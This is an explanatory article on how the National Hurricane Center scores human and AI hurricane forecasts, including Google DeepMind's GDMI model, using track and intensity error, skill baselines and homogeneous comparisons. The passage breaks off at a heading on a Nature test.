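# Verifying AI advisers in safety-critical forecasting and decision support

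## How forecasters use physics-based and AI models

In meteorology, verification means comparing forecasts with the weather that followed. Forecasting agencies verify their own forecasts and the models they rely on, which since 2025 have included artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help forecasters predict live hurricanes. Doctors and other decision-makers now take advice from AI too. Each of these systems is an adviser, meaning that its output informs a person who makes a decision, answers for it, and has to judge how good the advice is.

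The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) in Miami is a good place to study the problem because it publishes its methods and errors in full. It forecasts tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes, in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. According to *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), every six hours NHC predicts the position of each active storm's centre and its highest sustained wind at eight lead times, from 12 to 120 hours. A lead time is the time between a forecast's start and the moment it is about. These predictions form the official forecast, labelled OFCL in NHC's tables. Computer model output, called guidance, goes to the forecaster, and NHC advises the public to consult the official forecast instead.

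### From 1200 to 1500 UTC

A forecast cycle at the National Hurricane Center begins at 0000, 0600, 1200 or 1800 UTC and ends three hours later, when the center releases the forecast. The forecaster on duty first estimates the storm's current position and wind speed from satellite images and, if aircraft can reach the storm, measurements taken inside it.

Simple models can run from those values in seconds, but the large ones are too slow. The 1200 UTC run of the Global Forecast System (GFS), the main US global model, finishes at about 1600, an hour after the release. The forecaster therefore uses the 0600 run, shifted to match the storm's observed position and strength at 1200.

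The choice of guidance is wide. The agency's own list, the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models*, had more than forty entries in June 2026. A few of them show the range, including two from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF):

| Guidance | How it forecasts | Grid spacing | Forecasts per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFS | Physics-based, global | about 13 km | 1 |
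| ECMWF global model | Physics-based, global | about 9 km | 1 |
| HAFS-A, a US hurricane model | Physics-based, regional | 5.4 km, and 1.8 km near the storm | 1 |
| LGEM | Statistical, wind speed only | none | 1 |
| AI-GFS | AI, global | 28 km | 1 |
| ECMWF AI ensemble | AI, global | 28 km | 50 |
| GDMI, from Google DeepMind | AI, global, with cyclone records in its training | 28 km | 50 |

NHC also combines models into a consensus, which in its simplest form is a plain average. The track consensus TVCN averages up to six forecasts: the mean of a set of US global forecasts, the European and British global models, HAFS-A, a US Navy regional model and GDMI. It needs at least two of them. Other consensus models weight their members by past performance and correct their known biases.

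Forecasters then use their judgment, not a formula, to turn the guidance into the official forecast. Dan Brown, who heads NHC's operations division, explains why in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. He says individual models can "wildly flip" from one cycle to the next, so NHC's hurricane specialists use their experience to choose and blend the models that best capture a given storm.

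When NHC issued its release at 1500 UTC on 24 October 2025, Melissa was still a tropical storm. The currents steering it were weak, the models disagreed widely about its path, and it was uncertain how quickly the storm would develop. According to NOAA, NHC's parent agency, the official forecast four days before landfall had a major hurricane crossing western Jamaica, with a track error of only 11 nautical miles (20 km).

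### How each kind of model produces a forecast

A physics-based model, which NHC calls "dynamical", divides the atmosphere into boxes. In the GFS these are about 13 km wide and stacked in 64 layers. To run, the model needs a temperature, pressure, humidity and wind for every box, including the many boxes without measurements. Forecasting centres fill the gaps by combining the latest observations with a short forecast from the previous run. The result, called an analysis, is the best available estimate of the atmosphere at that moment. The computer then solves the equations of motion and heat to find how each value is changing, calculates the values a short time later, and repeats the process until it reaches the last lead time, which takes hours on a supercomputer.

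The equations can't directly represent anything smaller than a grid box, such as a thunderstorm, so global models approximate its effects with simpler formulas. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes how this limitation has led forecasters to use different models for a hurricane's track and its strength. Global models have been best at predicting the track because large-scale air currents steer the storm. Its strength depends on processes close to the core, which regional models represent better because their grids are much finer.

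An AI weather model uses a neural network instead of solving these equations. The network is a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. Developers feed it the state of the atmosphere at one moment in the past, compare its output with the state that came next, and adjust the numbers to shrink the difference. They repeat this using decades of past weather data. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, told Michigan Public (2025) that such models find patterns too subtle for a person to extract unaided.

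Google DeepMind trained the model behind GDMI on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and on IBTrACS, an international archive of nearly 5,000 past storms. NHC's list identifies the atmospheric data as ERA5, a "reanalysis", or reconstruction of past weather, that ECMWF produced by running a physics-based model through decades of old observations. The learned model therefore depends heavily on physics-based modeling, as Brown also pointed out. IBTrACS adds information about each storm's strength, which a reanalysis on a coarse grid tends to blur. In KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, NHC's director, Michael Brennan, says that earlier AI models, trained on large-scale data alone, forecast track well and intensity badly. He attributes part of the later improvement to training on NHC's best tracks, the agency's post-storm estimates of each cyclone's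 path and strength.

Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext Cyclones*, which ran live in 2025, forecasts in six-hour steps, according to its model card. At each step, the network takes in the state of the atmosphere on a quarter-degree grid and predicts its state six hours later, along with 16 quantities for any cyclone, such as its wind speed, its central pressure and how far its strong winds extend. That output becomes the input for the next step. Sixty steps make a 15-day forecast, which the trained network produces in less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips.

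The network has learned which state of the atmosphere tends to follow a given state, so its first step needs a starting state. This is the same sort of analysis that a physics-based model starts from. AI forecasts take little computation, but they still need satellites, aircraft, and the systems that turn their measurements into a complete picture of the atmosphere.

### Ensembles

An analysis is never exactly right, and small errors in it grow as the forecast proceeds. Sometimes these errors hardly matter, but sometimes they determine whether the forecast shows a hurricane hitting a city or missing it. A single forecast doesn't show how much they matter, so forecasting centres run an ensemble of many forecasts of the same situation, with small variations in the starting state or in the model itself. If fifty tracks stay close together, the forecaster can be fairly confident, but if they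 spread across the Gulf coast, the forecast should include a wide range of possible tracks.

GDMI is an ensemble mean, the average of the members' forecasts. A mean usually has a smaller error than a member picked at random, but it can mislead. If half the members' tracks turn north and half continue west, the mean track runs between them, along a path that may not match any member's forecast. Forecasters therefore need to see the individual members as well.

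According to its model card, the DeepMind ensemble's variation arises inside the network, and the system does not add random noise to its input. Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, describes the ensemble somewhat differently, as many runs from slightly different atmospheric conditions.

AI models run fast enough to produce very large ensembles. Google DeepMind produced 50 forecasts at a time in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026, although NHC's list of June 2026 still defines GDMI as a mean of 50. The extra members are meant to capture rare outcomes. If a storm has a 1-in-200 chance of strengthening explosively, an ensemble of 50 that represents the odds correctly will most likely contain no such case, and an ensemble of 1,000 will contain about five. Adding members does not ensure that an ensemble represents the odds correctly.

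### Why the errors should differ

In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett calls physics-based and AI models "highly complementary." He argues that their different methods produce different types of error, which helps forecasters see the full range of uncertainty.

Averaging the forecasts of a physics-based model and an AI model can reduce error because the two may go wrong for different reasons. A physics-based model goes wrong where its grid is too coarse or its approximate formulas fail. An AI model doesn't use those formulas or depend on fine detail in the same way, but it may go wrong where the training record is thin, as it is for the most extreme storms. If one model places a storm to the left of its true track and the other to the right, their errors partly cancel in the average, but averaging doesn't remove an error that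 both models share.

Conventional and AI models can produce very different forecasts, as they did for Hurricane Isaias in October 2026. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that conventional models at first took the storm towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle. Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle. Hogsett adds that conventional models did better in other cases.

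His description of AI guidance as "independent" needs some qualification. Both kinds of model start from an analysis of the present atmosphere, so if that analysis misplaces a weather system over the open ocean, both can inherit the mistake. The AI models also learned from a reanalysis that a physics-based model helped to produce. Only a comparison of actual errors can establish how independent the two kinds of model are.

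### NHC's use of AI from 2024 to 2026

According to Hogsett and Santos in *NOAA Updates on Science and Technology*, NHC had used simple machine-learning tools in its operational guidance for decades, but machine-learning models that predict the whole atmosphere were new. They describe 2022 to 2024 as a research phase, in which ECMWF and private companies showed that such models could predict cyclone tracks and NHC began to work with the models' developers.

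Experiments ran through 2024 and the first part of 2025. Norcross (2026) recalls in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that Google let outside experts run its model on past storms before the 2025 season, and that the results were good enough for NHC to consider the model's forecasts in real time. NHC signed a research agreement with Google covering data integration and validation.

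Brown dates the first operational use to late June 2025. During that season, forecasters had AI guidance from Google, ECMWF and NOAA among many other sources, but it was not dependable at first. Cangialosi and colleagues note that guidance from some of the AI systems did not reliably arrive in time for routine use, and GDMI was missing for the first two Atlantic storms. Even so, NHC drew on it when forecasting that Melissa, then a Category 1 hurricane, would reach Category 5, the top of the scale.

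By 1 June 2026, NHC had added GDMI to its consensus forecasts of track, intensity and the extent of strong winds. Plans for the year also included delivering GDMI in time for every forecast cycle and running further trials of NOAA's own AI models. NHC staff have also built experimental tools that combine up to thousands of AI forecasts into a probability that a new storm will form. One such forecast, from 30 March, carried the note "Verification TBD!" when Hogsett and Santos presented it.

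### Advice without reasons

When Isaias formed, the physics-based models kept shifting between projections and mostly showed a weaker storm on a different track from the one DeepMind's model predicted. From the first advisory, issued before the storm had a name, the National Hurricane Center's official forecast stayed close to DeepMind's and predicted a Category 2 hurricane.

Nobody could check the reasoning behind that guidance. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami who has advised NHC, told KJZZ that meteorologists do not know why an AI model gets a forecast right or wrong. Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami said this makes forecasters "a little uncomfortable". The model behind the guidance uses a 28 km grid, which is far too coarse to depict the core of a hurricane, and its developer, Google DeepMind, says how it predicts intensity so well remains an open research question.

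Physics-based models are also hard to follow in detail, but a meteorologist can often trace a bad forecast to a cause, such as a formula that produces too little rain near a storm's centre, and give the model less weight when similar conditions return. A neural network's rules are spread across millions of fitted numbers that don't correspond to anything meteorologists have a name for. Hogsett expects that in a few years research will explain more fully why neural networks produce the answers they do.

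Forecasters cannot wait for that. Brennan gave three reasons why his were willing to rely on DeepMind: it had proved "pretty reliable", the AI models changed less from one run to the next, and NHC knew what data had gone into the training. Only the first, past performance, bears directly on whether the forecasts come true. A model can change little between runs and still be wrong, and good training data show only what a network could have learned. The model's famous success with Melissa adds little to its record, and both Hogsett and Google DeepMind have warned against judging it by that storm. When NHC issued its first advisory on Isaias, it had about fifteen months of live AI forecasts to draw on, plus the reruns of older storms.

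## Measuring forecast error and skill against the observed storm

After each season, NHC compares every forecast it issued with its own best estimate of what the storm did, and scores the models the same way. Cangialosi and colleagues set out the rules in their report on the 2025 season. The rules matter because changing which forecasts count can shift an average error by several miles.

### The best track

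No instrument records a hurricane's exact centre and peak wind every six hours. Aircraft reach only some storms, and for the rest analysts estimate the wind largely from satellite images. After each storm, they review the evidence and compile the best track, a list of positions, wind speeds and storm types at six-hour intervals.

NHC analysts use judgment to smooth this record, because a hurricane's centre wobbles as it moves and six-hourly positions can't represent the wobbles properly. Cangialosi and colleagues give the example of a strong hurricane with a clear eye. Forecasters may know its position at 1200 UTC very accurately, but the best track may put it 5 to 10 miles or more away if the storm was briefly off its general path.

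NHC's forecasts therefore have an error even at hour zero, when the forecaster is only estimating where the storm is now. Some of that error is a real mistake about the position, and the rest comes from the smoothing, because a forecaster working live can't easily tell which wobbles are temporary.

An offset of 5 to 10 miles matters much more for short-range forecasts, because the official forecast's average error in the Atlantic in 2025 was 20 nautical miles at 12 hours and 162 at 120 hours. Over a whole season, though, the choice of record may matter little. The Met Office, the British weather service, scores its global model against the positions that warning centres issued in real time. Its *Tropical cyclone verification northern hemisphere 2025* reports that, in the service's experience, switching to best tracks usually makes only minor differences to the seasonal figures.

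The record is weaker for a storm's size. NHC has included the extent of strong winds in the best track only since 2004 and warns that these values are more uncertain. The record is weaker still for the distance from the centre to the strongest winds. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, by Alet, Andersson and colleagues, covers WeatherNext Cyclones, the model behind GDMI. It leaves this distance out of its results because the archive has too few observations. A referee quoted in the paper's *Peer Review File* (2026) noted that NHC began checking the distance after each Atlantic season only in 2021.

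There are two further reasons for some caution. First, NHC writes both the forecast and the record used to score it. If its analysts tended to overestimate storm strength from satellite images, the same mistake could enter both and would not show up as error. Second, GDMI's developers trained it on best tracks, using the values from US agencies, so it has learned to predict the best track, including its smoothing. Physics-based models have had no such training. This may give GDMI a small edge at short lead times that doesn't come from better weather forecasting, and the published scores can't separate that edge from real forecasting skill.

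### Which forecasts count

NHC scores a forecast only if the best track classifies the system as a tropical or subtropical cyclone both when the forecast starts and at the time the forecast is for. This includes tropical depressions, the weakest tropical cyclones, but excludes disturbances that have not yet become cyclones, remnants of former cyclones, and storms that have become extratropical. If NHC issues a special advisory between two regular ones, it still scores the original forecast, so the correction can't improve its record.

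In the Atlantic in 2025, these rules left 215 official forecasts at 12 hours, 111 at 72 hours and 64 at 120 hours. The number falls because many storms dissipate or change type before the later forecast times. The 120-hour average therefore describes mainly longer-lived storms, and part of its difference from the 12-hour average may come from this different mix of storms.

The rules also leave some bad forecasts unscored. If a model predicts that a storm will last five days and the real one dissipates after two, the last three days are not scored. If a model wrongly predicts that a storm will dissipate, there is no forecast position to measure. A referee of the WeatherNext paper, which follows NHC's rules, objected that the rules could favour "cautious" systems, which miss many storms and do well on the few they predict, and asked for each system's hit rate as well. The Met Office publishes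 such a figure for its own model, which in 2025 still contained the storm in 98% of Atlantic cases at 24 hours and in 91% at 168 hours.

### Error and bias

Track error is the great-circle distance between the forecast position and the best-track position, which is the shortest route over the Earth's surface. For two points at latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ whose longitudes differ by Δλ, on an Earth of radius R (about 3,440 nautical miles), it is:

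distance = R × arccos(sin φ₁ sin φ₂ + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ cos Δλ)

Suppose a forecast puts a storm at 26°N, 74°W and the best track has it at 25°N, 75°W. The error is about 81 nautical miles (150 km), close to the official forecast's average three-day error in 2025.

Distance alone doesn't show the direction of an error, so agencies also split the error into two parts. The along-track part measures how far the forecast was ahead of or behind the storm, and the cross-track part measures how far it was to one side. For a storm heading straight at a coast, an along-track error mostly affects the predicted time of landfall, while a cross-track error affects the predicted place. Across the northern hemisphere in 2025, the Met Office's five-day forecasts lagged behind the storms by 164 km on average, but their average cross-track offset was only 16 km.

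Intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast wind and the best-track wind, in knots. Both are the storm's highest one-minute average wind near the surface. If the best-track wind is 120 knots, forecasts of 100 and 140 knots both have an error of 20 knots.

Bias is the average of the forecast errors with their signs kept, so forecasts that are too high offset those that are too low. At 60 hours, the official intensity forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025 had an average error of 15.1 knots but a bias of −0.1 knots. At 120 hours, the average error was 20.4 knots and the bias was −8.8 knots, so the forecasts were too weak on average.

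Track bias is the average displacement of the forecast positions from the storm, including its direction. In 2025, NHC's five-day forecast positions were on average 120 nautical miles east-northeast of the storm. The average error was 162 nautical miles, so most of the misses must have been in roughly that direction. A forecaster can correct a bias that persists, but this one may not persist, since the bias over the previous five years was only 11 nautical miles.

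Averages also don't show how uneven the errors are. Between 2021 and 2025 the National Hurricane Center's mean track error was higher than its median at every lead time, because a few very bad forecasts, such as those for Philippe in 2023, raised the mean. For readers who want more than the averages, the NHC posts the error of every official forecast, going back to 1970 for the Atlantic, with the along-track and cross-track parts in separate files.

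### Skill and its baselines

An average error depends on the storms as well as on the forecaster. In 2025, NHC's 48-hour intensity error in the Atlantic was 13.7 knots, compared with an average of 10.0 over the previous five years and a target of 10 set under a 1993 US law on government performance. The increase doesn't by itself show that NHC's forecasting got worse, because an unusually large share of the season's forecasts involved rapid intensification, a rise in a storm's maximum wind of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, which is very hard to predict.

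To allow for this, NHC compares the error with that of a simple baseline forecast for the same storms:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

A perfect forecast has a skill of 100%, one as accurate as the baseline has 0%, and a worse one has negative skill. NHC's 48-hour intensity error in 2025 was more than a third larger than in the previous five years, but the baseline's error grew by a larger proportion, from 16.5 knots to 23.1. NHC's skill therefore rose slightly, from 39.4% to 40.7%.

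Skill is sometimes negative. At 24 hours, ECMWF's global model had an average intensity error of 14.8 knots, compared with 13.7 knots for the baseline on the same cases, which gives a skill of −8%.

The baseline for track forecasts is CLIPER5, the five-day version of a model named for "climatology and persistence". It is a set of regression equations fitted to past storms, which for the Atlantic are those from 1931 to 2004. According to the National Hurricane Center, its inputs are the storm's current and recent motion, its position and strength, and the date. It does not use data on the winds currently steering the storm. In effect, CLIPER5 continues the storm's present motion and bends it towards the path that storms in that place and season have usually taken.

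Decay-SHIFOR5 is the equivalent baseline for intensity. It bases its forecast on the storm's current strength, its recent behaviour and the usual course of past storms, then lowers the forecast intensity if the CLIPER5 track crosses land. NHC adopted this version in 2006. Accounting for land made the baseline harder to beat, with Atlantic errors about 5 to 15% lower than the older version's for forecasts up to 72 hours.

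NHC runs both baselines with the position and motion that forecasters had at the time. When it studies old seasons that lack these live data, it uses best-track values instead. CLIPER5 has substantially lower errors with best-track input, so comparing live forecasts against that version would make them look less skilful than they were.

Critics have argued that these baselines are poor measures of how hard a storm is to forecast. A storm can make a sharp turn that every modern model predicts well but CLIPER5 misses. They recommended a consensus of models as the baseline, particularly for judging forecasters.

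NHC replied with an unpublished study of the 1990 to 2009 seasons, which measured how much of the year-to-year variation in NHC's average errors followed the variation in the baseline's errors. This measure, called explained variance, is 100% if the two rise and fall exactly together and 0% if they have no linear relationship.

| Official forecast | Variance explained by the baseline |
|---|---|
| Track, 24 hours | 67% |
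| Track, 72 hours | 40% |
| Track, 120 hours | 23% |
| Intensity, all lead times | 50–69% |

NHC concludes that the baselines are "suitable, if imperfect" over a season or longer, and probably less useful for small samples such as a single storm. The figures support this conclusion for intensity and short-range track forecasts, but only weakly for five-day track forecasts, where CLIPER5's errors explained less than a quarter of the variation in NHC's. The study also had only twenty yearly averages. But NHC's forecasts improved over those decades and CLIPER5 did not, which would tend to lower the explained variance even if the baseline measured forecast difficulty well.

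Comparing forecasts with CLIPER5 helps to show whether they have improved from one season to another. Comparing them with a consensus baseline shows whether the forecaster did better than an average of the models, which is a much harder test. At 72 hours in the Atlantic in 2025, the official forecast's skill was 72% against CLIPER5. The same formula gives 18% against TVCA, the Atlantic version of the simple track consensus.

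If the question is which of two forecasts did better on the same cases, the dispute hardly matters. At 72 hours, CLIPER5's average error was 293.5 nautical miles, the official forecast's 81.4 and GDMI's 66.5:

- Official forecast: 100 × (293.5 − 81.4) / 293.5 = 72.3%
- GDMI: 100 × (293.5 − 66.5) / 293.5 = 77.3%

Any other baseline would change both percentages but leave GDMI ahead. GDMI's lead of five percentage points in skill corresponds to an error 15 nautical miles smaller, a reduction of 18%. The lead in skill is small because the baseline's error is so large that even a considerable difference between two good forecasts changes skill by only a few points.

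### The same cases for every model

The official error of 81.4 nautical miles is not the figure NHC gives for its season as a whole, which is 85.2. Both are correct. There were 111 official forecasts to score at 72 hours, but only 103 of them had a forecast from every model in the comparison. The averages also make it possible to work out roughly what happened in the other eight:

| Atlantic track forecasts at 72 hours, 2025 | Cases | CLIPER5 error (nautical miles) | Official error (nautical miles) |
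|---|---|---|---|
| All official forecasts | 111 | 293.6 | 85.2 |
| Cases that every model shares | 103 | 293.5 | 81.4 |
| Cases left out (calculated) | 8 | about 295 | about 134 |

NHC did much worse than usual on those eight forecasts, and for each of them at least one model had no forecast. Comparing GDMI's 66.5 with the official 85.2 would make GDMI's lead look like 19 nautical miles instead of 15, because the official average includes the eight poor forecasts while GDMI's covers only the shared cases.

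Measuring skill would not have corrected this, because CLIPER5's error on the eight cases was almost the same as its season average. Judged by that baseline, they were no harder than the rest. NHC concedes this weakness with small samples.

For this reason NHC publishes only homogeneous comparisons of models, in which it scores every model on the same set of forecasts. This restriction can raise the official forecast's measured error. At 120 hours the shared cases were harder, and the official error rises from 162.0 nautical miles over all 64 cases to 168.5 over the 59 for which every model has a forecast.

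The drawback is that a single model that is often missing can shrink the sample for all the others. NHC therefore admits a model only if it was available for at least two-thirds of the official forecasts at every lead time. The sample can still shrink to a third of the cases if two models each have two-thirds of them but miss different ones.

The Atlantic comparison lost only 8 of 111 cases. In the eastern North Pacific, GDMI was missing for the first five storms, and the comparison at 72 hours kept 87 of 116 cases. NHC reran that comparison without GDMI and found no notable change in how the official forecast did against the other models. This check is useful, but it can't show how GDMI would have done on the storms it missed.

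The rule also limits what the 2025 results can show about AI. GDMI is the only AI weather model in NHC's tables for that season. A model whose forecasts arrive too irregularly gets no score there, however good they are.

### Turning late models into early ones

A fair comparison must also use only the model output that the forecaster had in time for the forecast. NHC calls a model "early" if its output is ready during the forecast cycle and "late" if it isn't. The large physics-based models are nearly always late.

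To use such a model's 0600 UTC run in the 1200 forecast, NHC takes three steps:

1. It takes the run's forecast from hour 6 onwards, since hour 6 of the 0600 run is 1200, and smooths it.
2. It compares the run's position and wind speed for 1200 with what forecasters observed at 1200.
3. It shifts the forecast so that the two match at the start. If the run had the storm 20 nautical miles too far south, for example, the track moves north.

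NHC calls the result an interpolated model, which is why codes such as GFSI and GDMI end in "I". The name dates from when models gave output only every 12 hours, and NHC had to interpolate between those values before it could shift a forecast by six hours. The run may be up to 12 hours old, so a 0000 run can serve the 0600 and 1200 cycles but not the 1800 cycle.

The shift matters because a model may start with the storm in the wrong place. In 2025, the Met Office's global model started Atlantic forecasts with an average position error of 31 km. Shifting the track removes this initial error, but it can't correct a wrong forecast of the steering winds.

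GDMI needs the same treatment, because its network can't start until ECMWF's analysis is ready.

NHC's main tables show the errors of these shifted versions, without separating 6-hour-old runs from 12-hour-old ones. They therefore measure how useful a model was to forecasters, including the effect of its delay. A model whose new runs are excellent can score worse than a slightly less accurate model that arrives sooner.

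A developer who wants to know which model is better in itself has to assume the same delay for both. Alet and colleagues assumed a 6-hour delay for both their own model and ECMWF's ensemble, though they say forecasters usually get the ensemble 12 hours late. This favours ECMWF, so their model's lead would probably have been larger under real working conditions.

### An ensemble mean against a single run

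GDMI is the mean of 50 forecasts, while the GFS and the regional hurricane models in NHC's tables each produce one. On this kind of score, averaging gives GDMI an advantage unrelated to AI.

Suppose two members of an ensemble forecast winds of 100 and 140 knots and the storm reaches 110. Their errors are 10 and 30, an average of 20. The ensemble mean is 120 knots, and its error is only 10. If the storm reaches 90 knots instead, both members are too high, their errors average 30, and the mean's error is also 30. This holds for any number of members:

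error of the mean ≤ mean of the members' errors

Averaging helps when the ensemble members miss on different sides of the truth. When they all miss on the same side, the error of the mean is still no larger than the members' average error. A single run may therefore be as accurate as any one member and still be less accurate than the mean of fifty.

A referee of the WeatherNext paper called it "not fair" to compare the model's ensemble mean with a single physics-based run. The referee asked the authors to score individual members as well, or to compare means with means, and to explain why the comparison suits operational use.

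Alet and colleagues accept that the ensemble mean has a systematic advantage over single runs, but they defend the comparison because forecasters routinely use ensemble means and NHC's own reports score them alongside single runs. They also compare the full ensembles using probability scores, which are computed from the whole range of forecasts instead of its average. In the *Peer Review File*, they told the referee that their supplement showed individual members too. But the published supplement uses only the ensemble mean when it compares average errors with those of single-run models.

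Their defence works for a forecaster choosing guidance. If the mean is usually closer to the storm, it is the better advice, whatever the reason. But the comparison changes two things at once, so it is not evidence that a neural network predicts the atmosphere better than a physics-based model.

Another difficulty is that the mean in the evaluation includes only the members that still contain the cyclone, with a minimum of 30% of all members. In a 50-member ensemble, the mean can therefore describe a storm that only 15 members still contain, and its error doesn't measure how the other 35 performed.

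Physics-based ensembles show roughly how much averaging reduces track error. At 72 hours in the Atlantic in 2025, the single GFS run had a track error of 128.6 nautical miles. The mean of the related US ensemble had an error of 100.4 nautical miles, 22% less, even though the ensemble has a coarser grid. But in tests by Alet and colleagues on storms from 2023 and 2024, ECMWF's ensemble mean had a lower track error than its single run only from about three and a half days ahead. Averaging can therefore account for much of GDMI's lead over a single run, but GDMI's 72-hour error was also a third smaller than that of the US ensemble mean.

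## How AI hurricane models scored in 2025 and 2026

At most lead times in 2025, GDMI had the smallest track error of any forecast in NHC's comparisons. It did less well on intensity, particularly in the eastern North Pacific. The table shows some of the average errors that Cangialosi and colleagues published. Each cell lists the errors at 24, 72 and 120 hours, in nautical miles for track and knots for intensity.

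| Forecast | Atlantic track | Eastern Pacific track | Atlantic intensity | Eastern Pacific intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDMI | 26.4 / 66.5 / 173.1 | 27.5 / 45.3 / 87.3 | 9.4 / 14.6 / 21.9 | 8.6 / 12.9 / 16.7 |
| Official forecast | 31.1 / 81.4 / 168.5 | 27.3 / 52.6 / 111.9 | 9.3 / 14.6 / 20.4 | 7.9 / 10.5 / 14.2 |
| HCCA | 31.3 / 87.4 / 162.4 | 26.3 / 57.3 / 121.3 | 9.2 / 17.7 / 21.3 | 7.2 / 11.3 / 14.1 |
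| Simple consensus | 36.2 / 98.8 / 189.7 | 26.8 / 64.7 / 128.3 | 9.6 / 17.5 / 21.2 | 8.6 / 12.0 / 14.3 |
| GFS | 46.0 / 128.6 / 362.3 | 30.0 / 78.2 / 159.1 | 12.8 / 25.8 / 32.2 | 11.4 / 17.1 / 18.5 |
| ECMWF physics-based model | 37.8 / 102.7 / 174.5 | 35.1 / 71.0 / 136.1 | 14.8 / 29.6 / 35.3 | 12.6 / 20.3 / 26.0 |
| Number of cases | 170 / 103 / 59 | 157 / 87 / 49 | 174 / 104 / 59 | 157 / 87 / 49 |

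HCCA is a consensus model that weights its members and corrects their biases. Neither HCCA nor the simple consensus included GDMI in 2025.

GDMI had the most accurate Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 96 hours. Its lead over the official forecast had shrunk to about 2 nautical miles by 96 hours, and at 120 hours both the official forecast and HCCA were more accurate. In the eastern Pacific, GDMI was no better than the official forecast for the first day, but it became more accurate at 36 hours, and its error was 27% smaller at 96 hours. There is no obvious reason why its advantage should shrink with lead time in one ocean and grow in the other. Chance may have played a part, since few storms last long enough to count at the longest lead times.

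For Atlantic intensity, the average errors of GDMI and the official forecast were within a knot of each other from 24 to 96 hours, and GDMI was the best individual model over that range. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was more accurate than GDMI at every lead time. GDMI was the best individual model there up to 48 hours, but the regional hurricane models were more accurate after that. At 120 hours, HAFS-A had an average error of 12.0 knots, compared with 16.7 for GDMI.

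### How slight the lead was

Cangialosi and colleagues describe GDMI's short-range Atlantic track forecasts in their abstract as "slightly better" than NHC's. That is fair at 12 hours, when GDMI's error was 4% smaller. But from 24 to 72 hours its error was 15 to 18% smaller, with the largest gap at 60 and 72 hours.

The official forecast's lead over the simple consensus at 72 hours was also 18%, and the report presents that as an achievement. In the eastern Pacific, where GDMI's 72-hour error was 14% smaller than the official forecast's, the report says GDMI "excelled". The wording for the Atlantic may be milder because NHC's skill charts show a gap of 15 nautical miles as five percentage points.

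The gain in distance is modest compared with the remaining uncertainty. NHC draws its forecast cone from circles sized to contain two-thirds of recent official errors, and for 2026 the three-day Atlantic circle has a radius of 95 nautical miles. An improvement of 15 miles would narrow the cone somewhat, but forecasters would still need to warn a long stretch of coast.

### ECMWF's AI model

GDMI's results don't carry over to AI weather models in general. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), Michael Lowry writes that in 2025 ECMWF's AI model forecast track about as well as DeepMind's and better than ECMWF's physics-based model, but had negative skill on intensity. Lowry gives no error figures for it, and NHC's tables don't include it.

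*Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models persistently underestimate how strong storms are, and introduces a remedy for ECMWF's model. Alet and colleagues attribute the problem to training only on coarse analyses. ECMWF's physics-based model also had little or no skill in forecasting intensity in 2025.

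Alet, Andersson and colleagues ran two comparisons, described in *Supplementary Information*, to find out how training on storm records helps WeatherNext Cyclones avoid this problem. In the first, they trained the network on storm records but still worked out each storm's strength from the forecast atmosphere, and intensity errors hardly changed. In the second, they took the wind speed from the network's separate cyclone output, and the errors fell at all lead times.

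The network has learned which large-scale conditions go with which recorded wind speeds, and does not appear to simulate a stronger storm on its coarse grid. This works as long as the relationship holds for the storm being forecast, and only checking forecasts against new storms can show whether it does.

### Hurricane Melissa

DeepMind's GDMI model became famous because of Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with sustained winds of about 185 mph (160 knots) and killed dozens of people. According to KIOS's *As the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season ends* (2025), forecast models disagreed about the hurricane's path a week before landfall, and DeepMind's was one that correctly predicted both the path and the Category 5 strength.

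NHC's own forecasts were also very good. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, put the average five-day track error for Melissa at around 100 nautical miles, about half NHC's usual error. The agency forecast almost three days ahead that the storm would reach Jamaica at Category 5, the first time it had predicted that strength for a hurricane still in Category 1. Its forecasts of peak wind at landfall were also more accurate than those for the three previous Category 5 landfalls in its area, Michael in 2018, Dorian in 2019 and Otis in 2023.

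It is hard to establish how much of this was due to AI, because nobody can know what NHC's forecasters would have predicted without GDMI. Freedman reported that they cited the DeepMind model at the time as a reason for their confidence. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the model enabled NHC's advance warning. But the official intensity forecasts for Melissa had smaller errors than every model's, including GDMI's, at nearly every lead time, so the forecasters did more than copy it. According to the preview, better regional hurricane models, along with AI ensembles, also made forecasters more willing to predict very strong storms.

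Even if GDMI deserved all the credit, Melissa would be weak evidence about the model. Nobody chose the storm in advance as a test, and people remember it because a bold forecast came true. Forecasters also consult dozens of models, so after almost any storm at least one will look very accurate. Hogsett told Freedman that performance over a whole season matters more.

NHC's results for other storms in 2025 show why. Its track forecasts for Humberto were good, but it made large intensity errors as the storm strengthened rapidly. For Imelda, its track forecasts were poor and its intensity forecasts were excellent. Someone who judged the agency by Humberto's track or Imelda's intensity would think much better of it than someone who judged it by Humberto's intensity or Imelda's track.

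GDMI's record was also uneven, according to an analysis of the season that James Franklin, the former NHC branch chief, gave Freedman. When NHC scored forecasts for all the Atlantic storms that intensified rapidly in 2025, GDMI did about as well as HWRF, an older physics-based hurricane model, and worse than the official forecast. Its forecasts for Melissa alone suggest that it is exceptionally good at predicting rapid intensification.

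### The test in *Nature*

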